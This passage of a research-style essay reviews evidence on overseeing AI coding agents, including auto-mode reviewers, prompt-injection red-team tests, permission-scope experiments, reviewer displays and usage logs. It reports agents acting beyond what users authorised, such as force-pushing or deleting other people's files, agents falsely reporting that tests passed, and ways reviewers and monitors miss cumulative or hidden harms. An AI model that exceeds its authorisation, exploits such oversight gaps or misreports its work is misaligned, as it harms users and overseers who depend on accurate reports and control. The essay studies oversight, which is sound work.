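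The sample has only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also includes only actions that an employee refused or that came to light afterwards, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. The 17% can't be compared directly with the 11% from the August experiment to show that auto mode improved, because the August commands were plainly dangerous.

### Danger without consent

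In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. In one example, a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The user had said nothing about overwriting history. In other cases, the reviewer treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one.

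Judging whether a user has authorised an action is harder than recognising a dangerous command. Deleting a folder may be what one user asked for and a disaster for another, so the reviewer has to judge what a loosely worded request covers. Anthropic tried to improve these judgements by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but found no version that did more good than harm. A stricter reading of consent would presumably also block actions that users had plainly requested.

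A refund reviewer has the same difficulty. If a manager tells the agent to "sort out the complaint about order 81", the instruction probably covers a refund for one broken lamp. It may or may not cover an extra $20 for the inconvenience, and the reviewer can't tell by studying the payment more closely.

### Attacks by outside testers

Anthropic also hired outside companies to attack auto mode. During a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it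 had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Because Apollo kept some attacks back, this is good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had studied. But the post doesn't give false alarm rates from before and after the change, so part of the gain could have come from blocking more actions overall, whether or not they were dangerous.

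Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection in 72 scenarios, repeating each one ten times. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the automated reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Trajectory Labs published its post, and this may have changed the Codex result.

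The same test suggests that auto mode contributed little to the zero success rate. With all permission checks switched off, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded without its reviewer, and the reviewer cut that rate by about two-thirds. The test is therefore better evidence of how well the Claude models resist this set of attacks than of how well auto mode would protect an agent that had already fallen for one.

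A fixed set of attacks also can't measure how well a system resists an attack designed specifically for it. Three weeks after the announcement, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode with Claude Opus 5 that, by Rehberger's account, worked 80% of the time. The zero in 720 result is therefore not a guarantee, though one such attack doesn't give a miss rate for ordinary use.

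### Why another test found an 81% miss rate

The worst figure for auto mode, an 81% miss rate, comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The intention was always clear, but many requests left the exact target vague, and harmless and forbidden targets had similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected at least one target outside the permitted set, and auto mode let 115 of those 142 through.

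Part of the figure comes from actions that the automated reviewer never examined. The rules in the first step of auto mode let through 93 of the 253 actions, including 51 of the forbidden ones. Of the 160 actions that reached the reviewer, it blocked 29.7% of the forbidden ones (a miss rate of 70.3%) and 31.9% of the permitted ones, so it had essentially no ability to tell them apart.

Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic used cases from its employees' ordinary work, while Ji's team deliberately chose requests at the edge of what the user had authorised. They also tested one model on artificial tasks, with one run for each request. Auto mode helped little in these conditions. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with it and 29.7% with no permission checks.

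A later paper, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), offers a more specific explanation. The study ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The agents' automated reviewers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of forbidden actions, respectively. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that were in neither the user's request nor anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, one request asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose, but the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own.

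Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the missing limits, such as which person's files the agent could delete, and gave the reviewers the same recorded actions again.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
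| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and false alarms both fell. Making the reviewers stricter or more lenient would have reduced only one of the two, so the reviewers could now tell permitted actions from forbidden ones. When Yang and colleagues reran the full tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. The share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

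Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't reliably help when the limits weren't stated. In both Codex and Qwen Code, the stronger reviewer missed slightly more forbidden actions. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the slower stage and the program treats a refusal as a block. More information about the targets didn't help by itself either, since knowing that a file belongs to Sam is useful only if the reviewer also knows that only Alex's files may be removed. Across ten versions of a common reviewer, letting it also read the results of earlier tool calls raised misses from 58% to 62% without stated limits, but reduced them from 9% to 2% with the limits stated.

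Some mistakes remained even with stated limits. In one such run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and medium risk, but approved 16 of them. Yang and colleagues conclude that a product also has to specify what happens when an action looks harmless but lacks permission. The sentences they added came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Real users would leave things out, and nobody has measured how much of the improvement would remain if they did.

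The 81% is therefore a fair measure of what can go wrong when an agent with broad powers receives a vague request, but it is a poor estimate of how often auto mode misses actions the user has clearly ruled out. A person who saw only the same request and command might well have done no better, but neither study tested people.

### Harm that the command doesn't reveal

Clear limits don't help if the reviewer can't see what an action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 682 coding tasks, in which 19.7% ended in harm with no approval step and 14.8% with auto mode. These runs used other companies' models for both the agent and the reviewer, and the agent without approvals ran in a different surrounding program, so the five-point difference is only a rough guide to auto mode's effect in the product people use.

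Wu and colleagues also built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command did damage, each paired with a task in which the same command was safe. A reviewer that sees only the command and the conversation cannot reliably tell the two apart. In their tests, one such reviewer reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the safe commands. When it received a report of what the command had done in an isolated copy of the system, those rates fell to 7.8% and 1%.

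### Where the person belongs

The experiments give a strong reason to have an automated reviewer screen actions before a person does when most actions are harmless. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 tool calls are dangerous. A person who has to approve every call and performs like Anthropic's testers will stop one or two of the ten. Auto mode, at its March rates, will block about eight of them, along with 40 harmless calls. If a person then reviewed the blocked calls, about one in six would be dangerous instead of one in a thousand, and people are much better at finding things that turn up that often.

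But a person who reviews only the calls that the automated reviewer blocks never sees the other two dangerous calls, which run without human review. Auto mode's handover after repeated blocks doesn't prevent this, because it helps an agent that is stuck and restrains one that keeps trying, but a single mistaken approval never triggers it. A more cautious builder could send a person everything that the fast filter flags. That would include about nine of the ten dangerous calls and 850 harmless ones, so the reviewer would again be looking for roughly one dangerous call in ninety.

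Automated review also makes more financial sense for the shop's small payments. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong and a human review costs $1. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of the wrong ones, as the testers did with commands, a review would pay for itself only when a mistake would cost the shop more than about $735. An automated check that cost two cents and caught 89% would pay for itself above about $2, before counting refunds it wrongly refused. Wu and colleagues spent about two cents on a whole coding task, so the price is realistic. The catch rate is less certain, because none of these tests involved refunds. The automated reviewer would need at least the customer's message, the order and a clear rule, such as "refund only items that the customer reported as broken".

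*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that new interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan where it is available. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on. It explains that auto mode relies on classification and doesn't eliminate risk. In March, Anthropic had called it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

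This is consistent with the experiment, because the testers weren't careful reviewers. Suppose one production change in 1,000 is badly wrong and costs the company $100,000, an average of $100 per change. If auto mode misses 11% of these mistakes, the expected loss is still $11 per change. A person who catches half of those missed mistakes saves $5.50 per change, which justifies about five minutes of work at $1 a minute. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, and a person who catches mistakes at that rate saves 57 cents per change.

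A company can reasonably hope for careful review of production changes, because there are few enough for someone to read each one. The person who asked for the change should preferably review it, because they know what the request was meant to cover. Whether "clean up" included the customer database, for example, is the kind of question auto mode got wrong most often.

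## Experiments on what the reviewer is shown

A checkpoint in the right place still fails if the reviewer can't see what is wrong with the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code in the script.

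### A permitted file for a permitted auditor

A request can also be complete and accurate and still hide the problem. In the invoice example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, by Hossain and colleagues, instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to an auditor who should receive only summary totals.

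A reviewer can't see the violation in any single request. The agent has to read the invoice rows to add them up, it is allowed to create files, and the user told it to write to this auditor. The file breaks the user's rule because of what the agent put into it several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. To catch a cumulative violation, the reviewer has to know what the user allowed, what exactly is about to happen, and which earlier steps connect the two.

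The refund agent could break the shop's rules in the same way. If it refunds one lamp at $40 and the other an hour later, each payment is below the $50 cap. Only someone who sees both payments next to the customer's report of a single broken lamp will notice the mistake.

### Four displays of the same requests

Hossain and colleagues tested how much a display can help by recruiting 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigning 20 to each of four displays. Every volunteer approved or refused 12 proposed actions, for 960 decisions in all. The actions involved email, shared documents and purchasing, and some came at the end of 12 steps of work. Half of the actions broke a rule the user had set.

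The first display gave a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments of the tool call. The third added the user's original rule and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but with a statement that connected the relevant ones and gave the consequence. For the invoice file, this statement began, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It left the reviewer to decide whether this broke the user's rule.

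| Display | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's rule and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first display and the third, and by another 8.3 points with the fourth display, which included the consequence.

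People approved 39 of 120 unsafe actions with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence stated, but it is uncertain whether stating the consequence made the difference. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8, so the result is compatible with no effect. They describe their analysis as exploratory because they had not registered it in advance.

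Reviewers refused more legitimate actions with the fuller displays, so part of the drop in unsafe approvals could come from general suspicion. The signal detection formulas can separate suspicion from ability. Between the first display and the last, reviewers got better at telling unsafe actions from legitimate ones (*d′* rose from about 1.3 to 1.8), and they also needed less evidence before refusing (*c* fell from about 0.75 to 0.2).

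If reviewers were this ready to refuse in a shop where one payment in 50 is wrong, most of the payments they stopped would be correct. At the fourth display's rates, a reviewer of 1,000 payments would stop 15 of the 20 wrong ones and about 139 of the 980 correct ones. People who rarely see a bad request would probably refuse less often than these volunteers did, which would lower both numbers.

The consequence statement did not reduce unsafe approvals when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such actions with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to convey such a chain and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account instead.

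Naming a general type of consequence is probably not enough either. The standing rules in Yan's experiment, which gave the weakest protection of the three designs, covered types such as spending money or deleting something. Every refund spends money, so the reviewer also needs to know that this payment brings the total for order 81 to $80 and that the customer reported one broken lamp.

### Where the consequence statement comes from

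Hossain and colleagues designed the fourth display around four principles:

1. Show the user's restriction in the user's own words.
2. Show the exact tool, file and recipient from a record of the actual call, and check again if any of them changes after the review.
3. State the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps in one place.
4. Link every part of that statement to the recorded events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

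The statements the volunteers saw were correct. In ordinary use, a program has to work them out, and it can warn the reviewer only about violations it finds. Hossain and colleagues built such a monitor and tested it separately, without people.

The monitor records each tool call and keeps a list of sources for every file. If the agent makes a file *z′* from inputs *z*₁ to *zₖ*, then

*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*zₖ*)

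where *L* is the set of sources. In words, a new file inherits the sources of everything that went into it, even if the agent copied only part of each input. This keeps the monitor from losing track of sensitive data. But a proper file of totals also comes from the raw invoice rows, so the list of sources can't settle the matter. The monitor must also compare the way the agent made the file with the user's rule. It then classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown.

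Of 120 test cases with a violation, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and classified six as unknown. In 120 harmless cases, it raised five false alarms and classified two as unknown. When the researchers removed the links between files, the monitor found 60% of cumulative violations instead of 86%. Without the user's rule, it found 37.5%, and false alarms rose to 12.5%, so a general warning about sensitive data would be a poor substitute for the rule.

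The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Across 240 attacks on two small language models, unsafe actions went through 110 times without blocking and 13 times with it. The models completed 214 of 240 harmless tasks without blocking and 206 with it. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending only the unknown cases to a person, with a note on the missing evidence.

These results depend on complete records. When the monitor received only some of the events, it detected 64% of cumulative violations, and blocking the unknown cases reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. The test cases were also variants of just 24 scripted attacks. A shop whose refund agent has three tools could probably record everything, but the shell agent described earlier would be harder to track.

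Other researchers recommend related changes that they have not tested. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) suggests grouping an agent's actions by goal instead of listing them by time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that requests make clear whether an action can be reversed, and that users be able to refuse a whole approach instead of one action at a time.

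### Reading the record of finished work

In an end review, the reviewer may face a record of dozens of steps. The agent's final message is the easiest thing to read, but it leaves out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared final messages with the logs of 5,115 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a final message with four claims, and on average the messages referred to about one action in eleven.

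The false claims are more worrying than the omissions, since any summary has to leave things out. In one session the agent wrote that all tests had passed, although it had searched the test files without running them. When an agent had departed from its plan, its final message tended to resemble the plan more than the work it had done. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing the log and the plan beside the message, and marking any claimed result that no logged action verified.

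The full log is also hard to use. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and displays a long list of its steps with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, people used this standard display while running three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

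The second study tried three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the list. Each summary was used with different tasks, so these figures are weak evidence about which summary works best. People's explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because a sensible series of steps looks the same whether or not the agent carried out each one correctly.

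For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the list. The display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked every item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people each judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

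| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People recognised wrong answers about 40 seconds faster with the new display but did not recognise more of them. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that other people had rejected. With so few participants, the interval for the time saved includes no effect, and the interval for the rise in confidence after accepting a wrong answer only just excludes it.

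In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found a similar pattern with a different design. Their display opened live copies of the web pages the agent had relied on, with its searches and filters still in place, so a person could correct a wrong filter and see the new result. Fourteen people each checked eight answers. When their final answer was right, they took an average of 130 seconds with the live pages and 168 with ordinary links. They were right 82.1% of the time with the live pages and 75.0% with the links, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

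The time saving makes sense, because most of an agent's record is irrelevant to checking its answer. In 96 web tasks that Zhang and colleagues analysed, a person needed only about a quarter of the steps to verify the result. But a program that selects those steps can leave out one the reviewer needs, and a reviewer who trusts the selection may not look for it.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found a gap between seeing problematic actions and correcting them. How people supervised an agent had more effect on how many of these actions they were exposed to than on how well they could correct them.

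### Checking code that looked fine

In the experiments so far, people mostly judged evidence that someone had collected for them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people who had to find the evidence themselves. The 36 participants all knew at least basic Python, and each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not catch.

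The researchers had told the participants that the checks covered only basic functions, and the participants could read the code, run their own tests and question the agent. They still fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results.

One task was to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds. The faulty code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or running a sensible test with a cancelled charge might not have exposed the error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

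| How far people got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The largest drop came at an early stage, where people in 23 tasks checked the code only in a general way, such as by rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five other tasks, they produced the evidence that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

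After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had been wrong. Participants then fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the gain. Programming skill also seemed to matter, since beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests choosing a reviewer who could do the work themselves, even if somebody else has used agents more.

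An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, planting one false refund request a day would measure a reviewer's attention but do little to improve it.

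These results probably differ from Hossain's because of where the deciding fact was. For the auditor's file, it was already in the agent's log, and a program could show it to the reviewer. Rearranging the log would not have helped with the gym charges, because the fact did not exist until somebody ran the right test. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a display could list the requirements that no test has covered, but they haven't tried it. A refund reviewer faces both situations. The shop's records can show that the agent is refunding two lamps when the customer reported one, but someone may have to ask for a photo to find out whether the lamp broke.

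### Why confidence is a poor guide

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, asking reviewers how sure they were would have been a poor way to find weak reviews. In 34 of the 43 tasks where people missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the hardest task, only one person in 12 found the defect, but average confidence was still 4.08. In the first three tasks, people who fixed the defect rated their confidence at 4.30 on average, compared with 4.12 for people who missed it.

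In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, people using the standard display were clearly less confident after accepting a wrong answer than after accepting a right one, but with the improved display they were about equally confident in both cases. The marks beside the requirements may explain this. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's record, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, people saw a green tick.

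Hossain and colleagues found the opposite, with confidence matching accuracy better when people saw the consequence statement than when they saw the log. The error score for confidence, where 0 is perfect, was 0.143 with the statement and 0.164 with the log. Their statement came from recorded events instead of the agent's account, and it gave no verdict that people could adopt. That may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed, and no experiment has compared a display that gives a verdict with one that gives only the consequence. Hossain and colleagues also warn that a confident but incorrect statement could mislead reviewers, but did not test one.

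The amount of activity is not a much better guide, since people did extra checking in nine out of ten of Dissanayake's tasks. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful when each was compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden defect and missed another, and they rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, out of 5, on the one they fixed.

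Asking reviewers for the evidence itself would be more reliable. For example, a refund reviewer could be required to enter how many lamps the customer reported broken before the payment can go out. Unlike a rating of 5 out of 5, that number can be checked against the customer's message.

### What a fuller display costs

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took about 17 seconds longer with the consequence statement than with the short description. Volunteers also rated the work as more demanding with the consequence statement, at 43.0 on a standard workload questionnaire compared with 27.3 for the short description. At these speeds, a reviewer could answer about 220 short requests an hour, or 108 with the consequence stated.

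When there are more requests than a reviewer can handle, stating each request's consequence can reduce the share of unsafe requests stopped overall. Suppose 220 equally risky requests arrive and the reviewer has an hour. With the short description, the reviewer sees all of them and stops 45% of the unsafe ones. With the consequence stated, the reviewer sees only half of them and stops 76% of the unsafe ones in that half, or about 37% of all unsafe requests. Stating the consequence does better only if a rule or an automated reviewer can pick a half that contains at least 60% of the unsafe requests.

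This calculation probably makes the short description look more effective than it is. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, and half of the actions were unsafe, so the volunteers had little time to tire and good reason to be suspicious. Someone who answers 220 short requests, nearly all of them harmless, would probably stop far fewer than 45% of the unsafe ones.

The refund shop can avoid the trade-off if it keeps its $50 cap, because reviewing 60 requests a day with the consequence stated would take about 33 minutes. By the expected-loss rule, the extra 17 seconds are worth spending on payments that could lose more than about $90, assuming review time costs $1 a minute and 1% of payments are wrong. If each additional wrong refusal costs $5, the threshold rises to about $185.

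Someone reviewing a narrow agent's actions may need less reading time than these volunteers did. The volunteers had to follow up to 12 steps across documents and messages, whereas the reviewer of a refund request needs only the customer's complaint, the items in the order and any earlier refunds. Those facts fit on three lines, but nobody has yet measured how many wrong refunds a reviewer would catch with them.

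## Usage records: how people supervise agents at work

The volunteers in these experiments judged prepared cases with nothing of their own at risk. Usage logs record what people do when their own files and deadlines are at stake. These logs cover far more decisions than an experiment can, but they rarely show which approvals were mistakes, and most come from companies that sell coding agents.

### From approving each step to watching

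Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and the company's public API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude models. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it can't link separate API tool calls into sessions. For privacy reasons the researchers could not read the records, so Claude classified them, for example by how complex a task was and whether a person was involved.

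People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced people also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and stopping, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

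Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. New users approve each command before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt the agent later. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that people need to be able to intervene when it matters, and advises against rules that require a person to approve every action.

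The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks that people are watching closely. Someone who approves each command can stop the agent by refusing one, while someone who has switched prompts off can only interrupt. If a turn contains five prompts and the user refuses 3% of them, that user stops the agent at least once in about 14% of turns without interrupting it. Interruptions could therefore rise from 5% to 9% while people intervened less overall.

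Many interruptions are also unrelated to mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users interrupted the agent to correct it or supply missing technical context 32% of the time. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

The experienced users may also have wanted fewer prompts from the start, since they were heavy users. These figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

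Fewer interventions aren't necessarily a bad sign. Among Anthropic's employees, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Interrupting an agent works well when a task goes wrong gradually and someone can fix the result afterwards, as with a long edit to the wrong file. It offers little protection against a wrong refund, because the agent makes the payment in a single tool call.

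### When the agent stops to ask

The agent can also hand control back by asking a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Of the times the agent stopped itself, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to ask for missing passwords or access, and only 11% to get approval or confirmation before an action.

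These questions can reveal limits the user forgot to state, which an approval prompt for a single command is unlikely to do. But Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and the logs don't show how often it should have asked and didn't.

Independent records suggest that Claude Code asks for clarification less often than Anthropic's figures indicate. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted in about 4.5%. The researchers were surprised that the first figure was so much lower than Anthropic's. Their sample consists of early adopters working on public projects, which may explain some of the difference, and the two teams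 may have counted questions differently.

In *SWE-chat*, most correction came after the agent had finished a turn. Users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, ten times as often as they interrupted it. This is end review on a small scale, and the code being reviewed is still only a proposal.

People who often correct an agent can still miss problems. Users objected about as often in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code, but a scanning program found that those sessions introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the user and agent wrote the code together. People may hand everything to the agent on projects where security matters less, so a lack of checking may explain only part of the difference.

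### What a 97% approval rate can show

By August 2026, people were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are for safe, routine commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve them by reflex.

Records from other companies can be used to test that argument, because they show how many requests an automated reviewer approves when it examines every one. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. The reviewer handles requests to act outside a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can work freely. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a similar reviewer in the coding product Cursor.

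| Product | Who or what decides | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The user | 97% |
| Codex, inside OpenAI | An automated reviewer | About 99% |
| Cursor | An automated reviewer | About 96% |

The three products ask about different sets of actions, so the small differences between their approval rates mean little. The Codex reviewer approved 99% of real requests, yet it blocked 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Anthropic's paid testers, who let most dangerous commands through, could produce the same approval rate. We therefore can't tell from the 97% approval rate whether people are paying attention or approving by reflex. The controlled experiment is much better evidence that people overlook danger.

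The trend is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate in March 2026, so refusals fell from 7% to 3% in about five months. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. The agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, people may have read less, or those who refused most often may have moved to auto mode. Narrow allow rules should have raised the refusal rate, since they remove routine prompts and leave a larger share of doubtful ones.

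### Why people reject so many plans

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands. This is plausible because a plan arrives before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the task and has little to lose by rejecting it. A permission prompt interrupts work that the user wants to see finished.

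But a plan also contains more to object to. If a plan involves 16 separate decisions and the user objects to each one 3% of the time, the same rate as for permission prompts, the user will find something to reject in about 39% of plans. The two rejection rates could therefore differ this much even if users review plans and prompts with equal care. The calculation is only approximate, because real plans vary in length and their decisions aren't independent.

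People who ask for a plan probably intend to read it, but everyone in manual mode gets permission prompts, even if they don't want them. A fair comparison would show plans and prompts to the same people on the same tasks.

Users may also reject a plan as a matter of taste, or because they have just worked out what they want. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes Tang and colleagues' analysis of 11,579 sessions in Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers in those sessions rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined their requests as they went. For such a developer, the plan is the first clear statement of how the agent has interpreted the task. Rejecting it is a normal part of giving instructions and does not necessarily mean the plan contained an error.

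Such a rejection can still save time. In *SWE-chat*, only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the changes that users saved to their projects. If a user rejects the plan for code they would have thrown away, the agent doesn't spend time writing it. But the 39% doesn't measure how much harm plan approval prevents.

Reading a plan doesn't guarantee an independent judgement. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts took the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, even though that option was chosen at random.

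The 39% probably wouldn't apply to the refund agent. Its plan is nearly always the same, and a reviewer who sees it 300 times a day will soon treat it like any other routine prompt. Plan approval is more useful when the plans differ and the person reading them knows what the task is for.

### How people avoid the prompts

Approval rates cover only the prompts that people still see. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It adds that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow every command that starts a language interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers an interpreter rule about as broad in practice as one that allows everything.

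It's unclear whether those two percentages cover all active users or only those with a rule. If they cover all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they cover only users with a rule, about half did. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Other settings remove prompts too, and 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The checks were off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions. Some of these people may have been working on an isolated machine where little could go wrong, and the figures don't separate them from people who were tired of clicking.

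OpenAI has seen the same behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of users inside the company allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its restrictions off. Trębacz and colleagues also describe users switching to a mode in which the sandbox blocks nothing.

Prompts about harmless actions can therefore lead people to remove important prompts too. Someone who tires of approving a test command, for example, may write a rule that also removes the prompt before a deletion. Builders can reduce this risk by supplying narrow rules themselves. The refund shop could also prevent reviewers from creating any allow rule for `pay_refund`.

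A sandbox removes many approval prompts without anyone having to judge the actions. In OpenAI's illustration of its internal use, 9,280 of every 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, a person would have to review the other 720, which would take two hours at ten seconds each. The automated reviewer approves 713 of them and refuses 7. In four of those seven cases the agent finds a safer way to continue, and in the other three it asks the user.

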